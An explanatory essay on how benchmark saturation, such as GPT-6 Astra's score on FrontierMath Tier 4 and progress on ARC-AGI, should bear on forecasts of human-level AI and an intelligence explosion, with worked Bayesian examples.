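# Whether solved benchmarks should change forecasts of human-level AI and of an intelligence explosion

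## Benchmarks, saturation and the two forecasts in question

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. When it came out in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of them. In early September 2026, OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected version. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, designed the set to stay difficult for AI longer than earlier tests had. Most of the contributors are professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each spent some weeks on a small piece of research and then turned the result into a question with a checkable answer. Epoch once suggested on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). Astra solved the last problem that no earlier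 system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

People draw two conclusions from a case like this. One is that human-level AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), is nearer than they had thought. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested at Astra's launch that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI's launch materials make no such formal claim. The other conclusion is that an intelligence explosion will follow. On this view, if AI can do research mathematics, it will soon do AI research, each generation of systems will build a better one, and progress will outpace the people who started it. This forecast needs much more support than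 the forecast of AGI does.

### What goes into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, for example, a model reads a problem, reasons about it, optionally runs Python code, and submits a short program that returns the answer. The model's score is the share of problems it answers correctly, with missing answers counted as wrong.

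The benchmark does not grade reasoning, so a model can earn a point with either a full derivation or a good guess. QbitAI reports that at the launch all models together had solved three problems, and that their solutions relied on correct assumptions they had not properly justified. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

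The figures of 5% and 97.6% also come from different sets of problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the original set had 50 problems, two published as samples and 48 used for testing. *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, gives the best launch-day score as 6.25%, or three of the 48. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reports nearly the same score for OpenAI's o4-mini and zero for most other leading models. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven, after OpenAI had found more errors than expected and mathematicians had rechecked the problems. That left 41 for testing, so a score of 97.6% means 40 were solved.

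Nineteen of the fifty problems were faulty. If every fault had caused the marking program to reject the right answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the old set. Correcting the test may therefore explain some of the rise in scores, but probably not most of it, because scores climbed steeply both before and after the correction. They rose from three problems to 38% on the old set, where GPT-5.4 Pro held the record, and from 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 97.6% for Astra on the new one.

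A score also depends on the harness, the software around a model during a test, which determines its tools, memory, number of attempts and budget of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). In November 2025 Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens because they kept running out. Epoch AI's newsletter post *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that one run of GPT-5 Pro solved six problems and two runs together solved eight. The 97.6% comes from a table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, where each score is the highest that a model reached at any effort setting. Epoch has cautioned that OpenAI's own runs may use a stronger harness than Epoch's. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, changing only the harness raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%.

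OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 original test problems with their solutions, which raises the concern that leaked answers drove its models' scores. If they had, the models should have done better on those 28 problems than on the 20 that Epoch kept back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of the others. The gap was not statistically significant, but it gives no support to the concern. There is also evidence from outside OpenAI that its models can score this close to perfect. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a leaderboard that draws on Epoch's data, lists a run by Epoch itself on 29 September 2026 in which another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 100%.

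Many benchmarks come with a human baseline, the score that people reach on the same tasks under stated conditions. For FrontierMath, Epoch instead describes the time a researcher in the relevant branch would need, which is several hours for a typical problem and several days for the hardest. The problems cover most of modern mathematics, and probably no single mathematician could do well on all of them. A system may therefore outscore every individual on the full set and still do worse than each specialist in that specialist's own field.

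### Saturation and stagnation

OpenAI uses "saturates" for a score close to the maximum. Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated once every problem had been solved by at least one model in at least one run. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) offers a stricter definition, under which the leading models' scores must be statistically indistinguishable and approaching the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but not approaching the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. The definition does not include human performance, because good baselines are scarce and models can continue to differ from one another well above the human level.

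To test for likeness, Akhtar and colleagues take the gap between the best model's score, s₁, and the fifth-best model's, s₅, and divide it by the uncertainty of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n ]

The formula uses the square root of n, the number of problems, so that very large benchmarks do not look falsely precise. If R is below 1.96, the models count as indistinguishable at the usual 95% level. The saturation index, exp(−R²), runs from 0 for models whose scores are far apart to 1 for models whose scores are close together.

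Tier 4 is a good test of the method. At its launch, s₁ was 0.0625 and s₅ was presumably zero, since most leading models scored zero. That gives R = 0.68 and an index of 0.63. In September 2026 the five highest scores in OpenAI's table ranged from 97.6% for Astra to 73.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which gives R = 1.32 and an index of 0.18. The models count as alike on both dates, so the benchmark had stagnated in 2025, when they all scored near zero, and had saturated by 2026, when the best model scored near 100%. The index was higher when the models could do almost nothing, because it measures how close together the top scores are, not how high they are. Akhtar and colleagues warn against reading a cluster of low scores as a solved task. The 2026 result also depends on using the square root of n in the formula. If n is used instead, R rises to 3.3 and the five models no longer count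 as alike.

Readers of benchmark results can underestimate future progress when scores stall and overestimate what AI has mastered when scores saturate. Models that bunch together at a low score may still be followed by better ones. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that the models then available would not solve 70% of the problems however many times they were run, but that estimate put no limit on the next generation. A score at the ceiling gives only a lower bound on ability, because a system that can barely solve the hardest problem and one that solves it easily both get full marks.

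Harder tests are then needed to measure how far the ability goes. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved by August 2026. A system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which software checks every step, on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two, or 3%. Part of the drop from Tier 4 must come from requiring a complete formal proof instead of only an answer, but most unsolved mathematics was evidently harder than the hardest problems in Tier 4.

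Akhtar and colleagues found saturation in 29 of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined, and more often in the older ones. Having experts write and select the test questions helped limit saturation, but keeping the questions secret made little difference. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, argues that a benchmark is worth having even if models solve it on the day of its release, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. That seems right, but if nearly half of all benchmarks end up saturated, one more saturated benchmark is little reason to change a forecast. How fast it was saturated and what kind of task it tests are more informative.

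### What a timeline is a timeline of

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated level of AI arrives. The Manifold question about Tier 4 has the same form, but for scores rather than dates. At one point traders gave a 3% chance that the best score at the end of 2025 would be below 10%, a 50% chance of a score between 10% and 20%, a 28% chance of the next band, and small chances of higher bands up to 100%. A forecaster who names a single year for AGI is usually giving the median, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. New evidence can make arrival in the next three years a good deal more likely while barely moving the median, and that near-term probability is often what matters for policy.

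The date also depends on the milestone being forecast. OpenAI's Charter, which Business Standard quotes, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, uses a stricter definition, requiring AI to do better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has a much less demanding question on "weakly general AI", which requires one system to pass a short list of tests, including the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and an old Atari game. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses research milestones such as the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers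 without AI.

In mid-2026 the median forecast for weakly general AI on Metaculus was August 2028, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050 for their version, assuming it arrives before 2100. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the definitions. Comparing two Metaculus questions gives a cleaner test of how much the definition matters. The forecast for a more demanding question, about the "first general AI system", was October 2032, about four years later than for the weak version.

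A solved benchmark is much more relevant to some of these targets than to others. Weakly general AI is defined by a set of tests, so passing one can be part of the event that people are forecasting. Mathematics and programming matter a lot for a Superhuman AI Researcher, while legal work is irrelevant. The institute's definition covers every desk job, and a mathematics score provides no evidence about most of them.

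### Fast, accelerating and self-sustaining progress

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and machine intelligence would come to far exceed human intelligence.

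The loop in Good's argument is now called recursive self-improvement. AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough that progress keeps accelerating without more human researchers or more computing power. The loop could exist without an explosion if each generation improved on the last by a smaller step, because the easy discoveries come first, and the process then faded out. Good thought the explosion would follow "unquestionably", but it does not follow from the premise that machines can design better machines, since the steps might be too small. His argument also starts from a machine superior at everything. Present-day versions usually start from AI that is good at AI research, which is less demanding and would come sooner.

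People often confuse three claims: that AI progress is fast, that it is accelerating, and that it sustains its own acceleration. If an index of AI ability rises by 15 points every year, progress may be fast, but it is steady. If the yearly gains are 10, 15 and 22 points, progress is accelerating, but the reason may be that companies double their spending on chips and staff each year. In that case, the acceleration ends when the money runs out. Progress sustains its own acceleration only if the gains would keep growing with staff and computing power held constant, because AI does more and more of the work. Only this last pattern is an intelligence explosion, and scores alone are not enough to identify it, because the curve looks the same whatever the cause.

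The Tier 4 scores cannot establish that progress accelerated. Successive OpenAI models scored about 6%, 13%, 38%, 83% and 98%, and the problem set was corrected between the third and fourth scores. The gains grow and then shrink. Steady improvement tends to produce this pattern on a test capped at 100%, because models solve few problems while nearly all are too hard for them, many as they pass the middle of the difficulty range, and eventually have none left to solve.

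### The chain from a score to an explosion

The route from "AI has solved this benchmark" to "an intelligence explosion is coming" has four steps.

1. From a score to an ability. The model must have solved the problems through a skill that it also has outside the test, and not through its harness, leaked answers or shortcuts. Even then the skill may be narrow. Astra leads in mathematics but trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering on Epoch's indices, as reported by Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.
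2. From an ability to a date. The new ability must have come sooner than forecasters expected, and it must be one of the things that still stood between existing systems and the level of AI in the forecast.
3. From fast progress to AI that speeds up AI research. Systems that do well on set problems must also make real research go faster, including the parts that are slow for other reasons, such as waiting for experiments to run.
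4. From a speed-up to an explosion. Each improvement must make the next one easier by more than the growing difficulty of the research makes it harder, and no outside limit must stop the process early.

If any step fails, the benchmark result doesn't support the forecast, though better evidence still might. For example, a direct measurement of how much faster an AI company's research runs with AI than without it would be evidence about the third step, regardless of how any model scored in mathematics.

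## How much one solved benchmark should move a forecast

Suppose a model has solved a benchmark through a skill that it also has outside the test. The result should shorten an AGI timeline only if it was more likely in a world where AGI is near than in one where AGI is far off. Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. The rule is simplest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 30% becomes odds of 3 to 7. Then

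new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if AGI is near, divided by the probability of the same result if it is not.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2032. She thinks a hard benchmark has a 60% chance of being solved this year if AGI will arrive by 2032, and a 30% chance if it won't. If the benchmark is solved, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.3 = 2, so her odds go from 3/7 to 6/7, which is a probability of 6/13, or 46%.

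The benchmark's difficulty affects the update only through those two probabilities. An easier test, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.45, would have moved her forecast just as far. The result also depends heavily on her starting point. With the same ratio, a forecaster who began at 5% ends at about 10%, and one who began at 70% ends at 82%. Two people who agree entirely about a benchmark can therefore still disagree widely about AGI after it is solved.

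A few months later, an AI system solves a second benchmark in the same field. If the forecaster multiplies her odds by 2 again, her forecast rises from 46% to 63%. But the skill that solved the first benchmark probably helped to solve the second, so after the first result she should have expected the second whether or not AGI is near. Suppose she now gives the second result a probability of 0.9 if AGI is near and 0.75 if it is not. She should then multiply her odds by only 1.2, which raises her forecast to 51%. Multiplying by 2 again makes the forecast 12 points too high because it counts the same evidence twice.

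This mistake is easy to make because companies announce results in batches. Ten record scores in one launch, each counted as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, would take a forecast from 30% to 99.8%. But benchmark scores are far from independent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks, shows the best scores rising on all the tests over the same years. A second result should get a ratio close to the first one's only if it comes from a field where success on the first test gave little reason to expect it.

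### Results that forecasters already expected

The forecaster's two probabilities also determine how her forecast should change if the benchmark is still unsolved at the end of the year. The chance of that was 0.4 if AGI is near and 0.7 if it is not, a ratio of 0.57, so her forecast drops from 30% to 20%. Before the year began, she put the chance that the benchmark would be solved at 39%. Weighting the two possible forecasts by their chances gives 0.39 × 46% + 0.61 × 20%, which equals her original forecast of 30%.

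Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, calls this rule *Conservation of Expected Evidence* in an essay of that name. For a hypothesis H and a possible observation E,

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

where P(H|E) is the probability of H once E has happened. If success would raise a forecast, then failure must lower it. Someone who shortens their timeline whenever a benchmark falls, but puts every surviving benchmark down to the difficulty of the test, is breaking the rule.

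A result that arrives when everyone expected it has almost no effect on a forecast. Suppose a benchmark has a 99% chance of being solved this year if AGI is near and a 93% chance if it is not. Solving it raises the forecast that AGI is near from 30% to 31%, while leaving it unsolved would cut the forecast to 6%. If the benchmark were certain to be solved in either case, the result would change nothing. More generally, the probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E, P(H|E), can never exceed P(H)/P(E), so a result that the forecaster thought 95% likely cannot lift a forecast of 30% above 32%, however impressive it looks. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to people who grew much more worried about AI risk when OpenAI released GPT-4. He argues that their reaction made sense if they had not expected AI to improve so much so soon, or if they had learned something else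 they did not expect.

A record score can even lengthen a timeline. Suppose the best score on a test rises from 40% to 60%. If short timelines implied a score near 80%, the probability of a score around 60% might have been 0.15 under short timelines and 0.3 under long ones. That likelihood ratio of 0.5 would lower a forecast of AGI by 2032 from 30% to 18%. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used similar reasoning when he lengthened his timeline in August 2025.

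How a given pace of progress should change a forecast depends on the pace the forecaster expected. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research within a few years. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts actual progress at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. If that pace continued, a milestone two years into the scenario would arrive three to ten months late. Anyone who had taken AI 2027 as their forecast should have lengthened their timeline, while anyone who had expected half its pace should have shortened theirs.

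Conservation of expected evidence requires only that the possible changes in a forecast average to zero, weighted by their probabilities, so a good forecast need not be as likely to rise as to fall. In the example with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.93, the forecaster can be almost sure that her forecast will rise by a point, because a small chance of a large drop balances the likely rise. A timeline that has shortened slightly after each of the last ten releases is therefore not by itself a sign of bad reasoning.

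### The work that remains after the test

To estimate how far the whole timeline should move, a forecaster can split the time until AGI into the time until the benchmark is solved and the time the remaining work will take. A probability for a single year does not show this.

AGI date = date the test falls + remaining work ÷ speed of progress

Suppose a forecaster expected a benchmark to be solved in 2028 and AGI to take ten more years of work, arriving in 2038, but the benchmark is solved in 2026. If the remaining work is unchanged and goes at the expected speed, her AGI forecast also moves two years earlier, to 2036. If the early result shows that all AI progress is 1.5 times as fast as she had thought, the ten years shrink to 6.7 and her forecast moves to about 2033. If solving the benchmark is not a step toward AGI at all, her forecast stays at 2038.

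The case for 2033 needs the most support. If the forecaster made her prediction in 2022, she expected the test to last six years and it lasted four, so she might infer that progress is 1.5 times as fast as she thought. But the test may have been easier than she thought. In that case progress has not sped up, twelve years of work remain instead of ten, and AGI stays in 2038 even though the test was on the path. She cannot tell from one early result which explanation is right. Early results on several unrelated tests would favour faster progress, because she is unlikely to have overestimated the difficulty of all of them.

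Even if progress on tests has really accelerated, progress on the remaining work may not have. Developers can quickly improve AI at whatever they can measure, since each attempt gets a score. The work that remains after a benchmark is solved tends to be work nobody has managed to turn into a benchmark, such as judging which research question deserves attention. If progress on that work is slower, dividing all ten years by 1.5 gives too early a date for AGI.

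In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) built a detailed version of this model to accompany AI 2027. They used RE-Bench, a set of AI research and engineering tasks such as writing scripts to train models. They defined saturation as a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human would average, and forecast it for 2026 by fitting a curve to past record scores. They then forecast when AI would reach the level of a superhuman coder, which can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. To estimate the time between saturation and a superhuman coder, they listed the ways in which real work is harder than RE-Bench and judged how long AI would take to close each gap, in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

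Lifland's median estimates add up to about 42 months: 18 for handling projects that take a person about a month, 3 for large codebases, 6 for working without ready-made feedback, 1.4 for several connected projects, 1.7 for specialised knowledge, 6.9 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for anything the list had missed. Jurkovic's estimates add up to about 33 months, and those of the FutureSearch forecasters to about 75. These totals are rough because the distributions are lopsided, so their medians don't add exactly. The model then shortens the wait to allow for AI helping with the research.

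The saturation date alone does little to narrow the forecast. Lifland and FutureSearch used the same distribution for when RE-Bench would saturate, yet this model's median for a superhuman coder was 2028 with Lifland's gap estimates and 2032 with FutureSearch's. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* treats the saturation date as a rough point of agreement and argues that an AI which saturates RE-Bench might still be very far from the target. Lifland's 80% range for the first gap alone was 2 to 144 months. Because the gaps probably have causes in common, Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that if one takes unusually long to cross, the others probably will too, which widens the range for the total. They later found an error in their code that overstated how much AI would speed up the research in between. The error had moved the model's median by about nine months, close to the effect of a benchmark being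 solved a year early.

*Comments on AI 2027* records the objection that this way of forecasting has a poor track record, because people are bad at judging which abilities a job requires and discover new gaps after AI closes the old ones. It replies in part that solving earlier benchmarks was more obviously not enough for AGI, but concedes that people once thought chess was a problem only an AGI could solve. The model includes 5.5 months for omissions to account for this problem, while FutureSearch allowed nearly 15. Both numbers are guesses, and the chess example suggests erring on the high side.

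### Necessary and sufficient conditions

The mistake about chess was to treat a skill as sufficient for AGI. If a test were sufficient, any system that solved it would be an AGI. A test is necessary if every AGI could solve it, although lesser systems might solve it too. As long as a necessary test remains unsolved, AGI has not arrived. Solving it removes one obstacle, but the others remain. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, sees success on them as a sign of some ability to handle unfamiliar problems, not proof of AGI.

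How much it matters that AI has overcome one obstacle depends on whether developers must tackle the obstacles in sequence or can work on all of them at once. The remaining-gap model assumes a sequence, so time saved on one stage brings AGI closer. If the work goes on in parallel, AGI arrives when the slowest part is finished. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to master research mathematics in 2028 and learning on the job over many months in 2038. If AI masters mathematics in 2026 instead, the expected date for AGI is still 2038. If AI masters learning on the job two years early, AGI arrives in 2036.

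In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that a system that outperforms people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. A forecaster should therefore learn the most from a benchmark that tests the ability she expects AI to gain last.

### Why a new benchmark is likely to fall

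People usually build benchmarks out of tasks that current AI systems fail. Designers often test candidate questions on existing models and drop the ones the models get right. This gives a new benchmark a low starting score and sets its difficulty just above what AI can already do.

Suppose question difficulty runs from 0 to 100 and the best model can answer everything up to 50. Designers write a new test with questions between 50 and 70. The next model can answer everything up to 70, so the best score on the test jumps from 0% to 100%. On a test with questions spread evenly over the whole range, the same improvement would have raised the score from 50% to 70%. The jump comes mostly from where the designers placed the questions. Sceptics who cite a new benchmark that AI systems fail are also citing a result that the designers selected for, so the low starting score is no more informative than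 the jump.

Solving a benchmark is stronger evidence of fast progress if the benchmark was far too hard for the models available when it was designed. The solving of FrontierMath Tier 4 within fourteen months is therefore better evidence than the solving of a test that models could already nearly pass.

Earlier benchmarks give a starting estimate of the probability that a test is solved even if AGI is not near. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Their main example, a set of multiple-choice exams known as MMLU, took closer to three years. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to the level of human experts. If half of all leading benchmarks are solved within two years, and the chance is the same each year, that yearly chance is about 29%, close to the 0.3 in the worked example. If three-quarters are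 solved within two years, the yearly chance is 50%, the likelihood ratio drops to 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and the forecast rises from 30% to only 34%.

Readers also see a selected sample, because the news mostly covers benchmarks that have been solved. With ten independent benchmarks, each with the probabilities in the worked example, the chance that at least one is solved this year is over 99.9% if AGI is near and 97% if it is not. Someone who hears only that "a benchmark has been solved" has therefore learned almost nothing, and should move from 30% to 31%. The ratio of 2 applies only if the forecaster picked the benchmark in advance or has also checked the others.

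### The case for a large update

The best argument for a large update is based on the forecaster's record. If results are repeatedly far above her predictions, the most likely explanation is that her model of AI progress is wrong, and she used the same model to predict when AGI will arrive.

In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict how AI would do on several benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests. *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt 2022) reports that progress on MATH was much faster than they predicted. According to his follow-up, *AI Forecasting* (2023), the first year's results lay in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions, and Steinhardt and the experts he had spoken to had also underestimated progress.

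A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly such results should reduce confidence in a model. A forecaster gives a 10% chance that progress is much faster than her model assumes. A result then lands in the top 5% of her model's predicted range. If the faster view gave a result that high a 30% chance, the result is six times as likely under that view, and the view's probability rises from 10% to 40%. A second, independent result with the same ratio raises it to 80%. If both results come from the same models in the same year, a ratio of 2 may be fairer for the second, which gives 57%. Double counting exaggerates this argument too, but a rise from 10% to 57% is still a large change after two results.

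Steinhardt did revise his model, and in July 2022 he registered his own forecasts for the following year. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, about where they should fall if his model was sound. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* identifies Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, as the one exception, with a median forecast 20 percentage points too low. Part of that error reflected expectations about reporting more than about ability, because many respondents thought AI companies would be reluctant to report high scores on a cybersecurity test.

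Forecasters may thus have corrected their benchmark predictions, in which case they will learn little from the next solved benchmark. But they may not have adjusted their AGI forecasts to match. If someone moves their forecast for when a test will be solved from 2028 to 2026 and leaves AGI at 2038, they have added two years to the time they expect between solving the test and reaching AGI, whether or not they noticed. They need a reason for this, such as evidence that the test was easier than it looked.

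### The case for a small update

Those who favour a small update argue that a benchmark measures a narrow skill, which AI could master whether or not it is close to AGI. Chess is the standard example. On this view, the benchmark is about as likely to be solved if AGI is far away as if it is near, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

The main dispute about AGI is whether AI companies can reach it by scaling up existing methods with more data and computing power, or will need fundamentally new ones. Sarma and colleagues observe that people on both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising. If so, rising scores can't show which side is right. They think better evidence would be whether the improvements extend to tasks unlike anything in training, to reasoning about cause and effect, and to long problems with many steps.

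The table gives illustrative numbers for each side, for the same 30% forecast and the same test that fell two years early.

| | Large update | Small update |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the test falls this year if AGI arrives by 2032 | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that it falls this year if AGI does not | 10% | 50% |
| Likelihood ratio | 6 | 1.2 |
| Revised chance of AGI by 2032 | 72% | 34% |
| Chance that all progress is 1.5 times faster (AGI in about 2033) | 80% | 10% |
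| Chance that the remaining work is unchanged (AGI in 2036) | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that the test is off the path (AGI in 2038) | 0% | 70% |
| Average AGI date, previously 2038 | 2033 | 2037 |

The two sides agree on how likely the benchmark was to be solved if AGI is near. They disagree about how likely it was to be solved if AGI is not near, and about what the surprise implies for the work that remains. The 10% estimate looks too low for an ordinary benchmark, given how often benchmarks are solved, though it might suit one designed to be far beyond current models. The 50% estimate is reasonable for a sceptic who expected the benchmark to be solved soon, but a sceptic who predicted it would last a decade cannot switch to 50% afterwards.

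Forecasters can guard against this by writing down their probabilities beforehand. *Some of my predictable updates on AI* lists predictions for the next year or so and how to revise the forecast if they fail. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that one person use the structure of another's model but fill in their own probabilities, which shows where the two disagree.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried something similar on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. For *Conditional Trees*, it interviewed 21 AI experts and three highly skilled generalist forecasters, and used the interviews to produce 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views. It then had eight such generalists forecast the risk under different answers, to measure how informative each question was. A simple version of that measure is the average size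 of the change in the forecast across the benchmark's possible results. In the worked example, this is 12.6 percentage points, or about 4 with the small-update numbers. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* found that sceptics and worried participants mostly ranked different questions highest. The sceptics put little weight on theoretical arguments but would change their minds if AI systems demonstrated dangerous abilities in the real world. If disagreements about timelines are similar, a benchmark that one side finds decisive may barely change the other side's forecast, even when both reason correctly.

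## What solving ARC-AGI did and did not show

ARC-AGI is one of the best-known series of benchmarks. Chollet, who is sceptical of existing methods, built the first test in 2019, when he was a researcher at Google, to measure an ability he thought AI systems lacked. AI systems failed it for five years but have since solved it and a second version. They have also solved a third version, under one of two sets of test conditions.

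### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected to judging AI by its skill at particular tasks. With enough practice games, a developer can make a program that plays chess extremely well, but its skill doesn't show how quickly it would learn a different game. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his formula averages this quantity over many tasks:

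(skill × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The less a system's training and its developer's foresight prepared it for a task, the harder it is for the system to generalise to that task. If two systems reach the same skill at a task equally unfamiliar to both, but one used half as much total prior knowledge and experience, that system counts as twice as intelligent on the task.

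Measuring all of a system's prior knowledge is impractical, so Chollet tried to make the relevant knowledge the same for every test-taker. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, uses only ideas that people seem to have from early childhood, such as objects, counting, symmetry and contact. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering answers to other puzzles should not help.

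In one puzzle from the paper, a red object moves toward a blue one until they touch. Suppose the first example shows a red shape with four empty cells between it and a blue shape below, and the answer grid shows the red shape resting on the blue one. Both "move red down four cells" and "move red until it touches blue" fit this example. In a second example, the red shape starts seven cells to the left of the blue one and ends up beside it, which rules out the first rule. The solver then gets a new grid and must produce the answer, choosing the grid's size and the colour of every cell. The answer fails if even one cell is wrong. The 2019 rules allowed three attempts.

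An ARC score is the share of puzzles solved, so it leaves out the denominator of Chollet's formula. A system that has practised on a million similar puzzles gets the same credit for solving one as a child who has never seen such a puzzle. Chollet also admitted that nobody had shown that ARC scores predict performance on anything else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a definition tied so closely to one kind of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that kind of puzzle.

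### From o3 to Astra

| Version | Launch | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020); 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 75.7% and 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | about 3% (o3, 2025) | 84.6% (February 2026); 95.0% (OpenAI's own table, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 30.16% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026); 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

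The first breakthrough came from o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), an analysis by ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, reports that o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle, at about $27 a puzzle. With 1,024 samples it scored 87.5%, at about $4,560 a puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle, and Chollet has said that average people scored about 85%. So o3's accuracy was close to an average person's, but it cost roughly five to 900 times as much.

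The dollar figures are rough because OpenAI had not set a price for the version that ARC Prize tested. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) quoted $6,677 for a run on 400 public puzzles. ARC Prize's revised table gives $66,772 for the same run, although the tokens it used would cost about $8,900 at the price ARC Prize now applies to o3. It is clearer that efficiency varies widely. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, found that it can differ by a factor of more than a thousand between systems with similar accuracy.

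A large ensemble of low-compute programs from a public competition also reached 81% on another hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Competitors wrote those programs specifically for ARC, and the programs are not generally intelligent. o3 was more interesting because OpenAI had built it for general use, although OpenAI had also trained it on 75% of the public training puzzles.

ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but required more steps of reasoning. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the first version. Chollet had guessed that o3 might score under 30%, and it scored about 3%. Part of the drop from its score on the first version may be due to a change of model, because OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025 from the one ARC Prize had tested in December 2024. Within eleven months of ARC-AGI-2's launch, the best score on it had reached 84.6%.

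The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that practice on similar puzzles explains some of this rise. A company can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The foundation's evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC files store colours as numbers, and the model correctly wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, although the prompt had not mentioned the colour code. The model had clearly seen ARC material, but much of that material is public, and the example doesn't show how much seeing it raised the model's score.

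### A test of learning by doing

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games that AI developers had not seen. The player looks at a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to seven actions, but gets no instructions and must work out both what the actions do and how to win. The score depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the AI took, and h is roughly the median for people who completed the level on their first try. An AI that takes fewer actions than h gets slight extra credit, but a game's score can't exceed 100%. Taking twice as many actions as h reduces the level's score to 25%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, an AI that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores 40%. If it needed twice as many actions on those three levels, it would score 10%.

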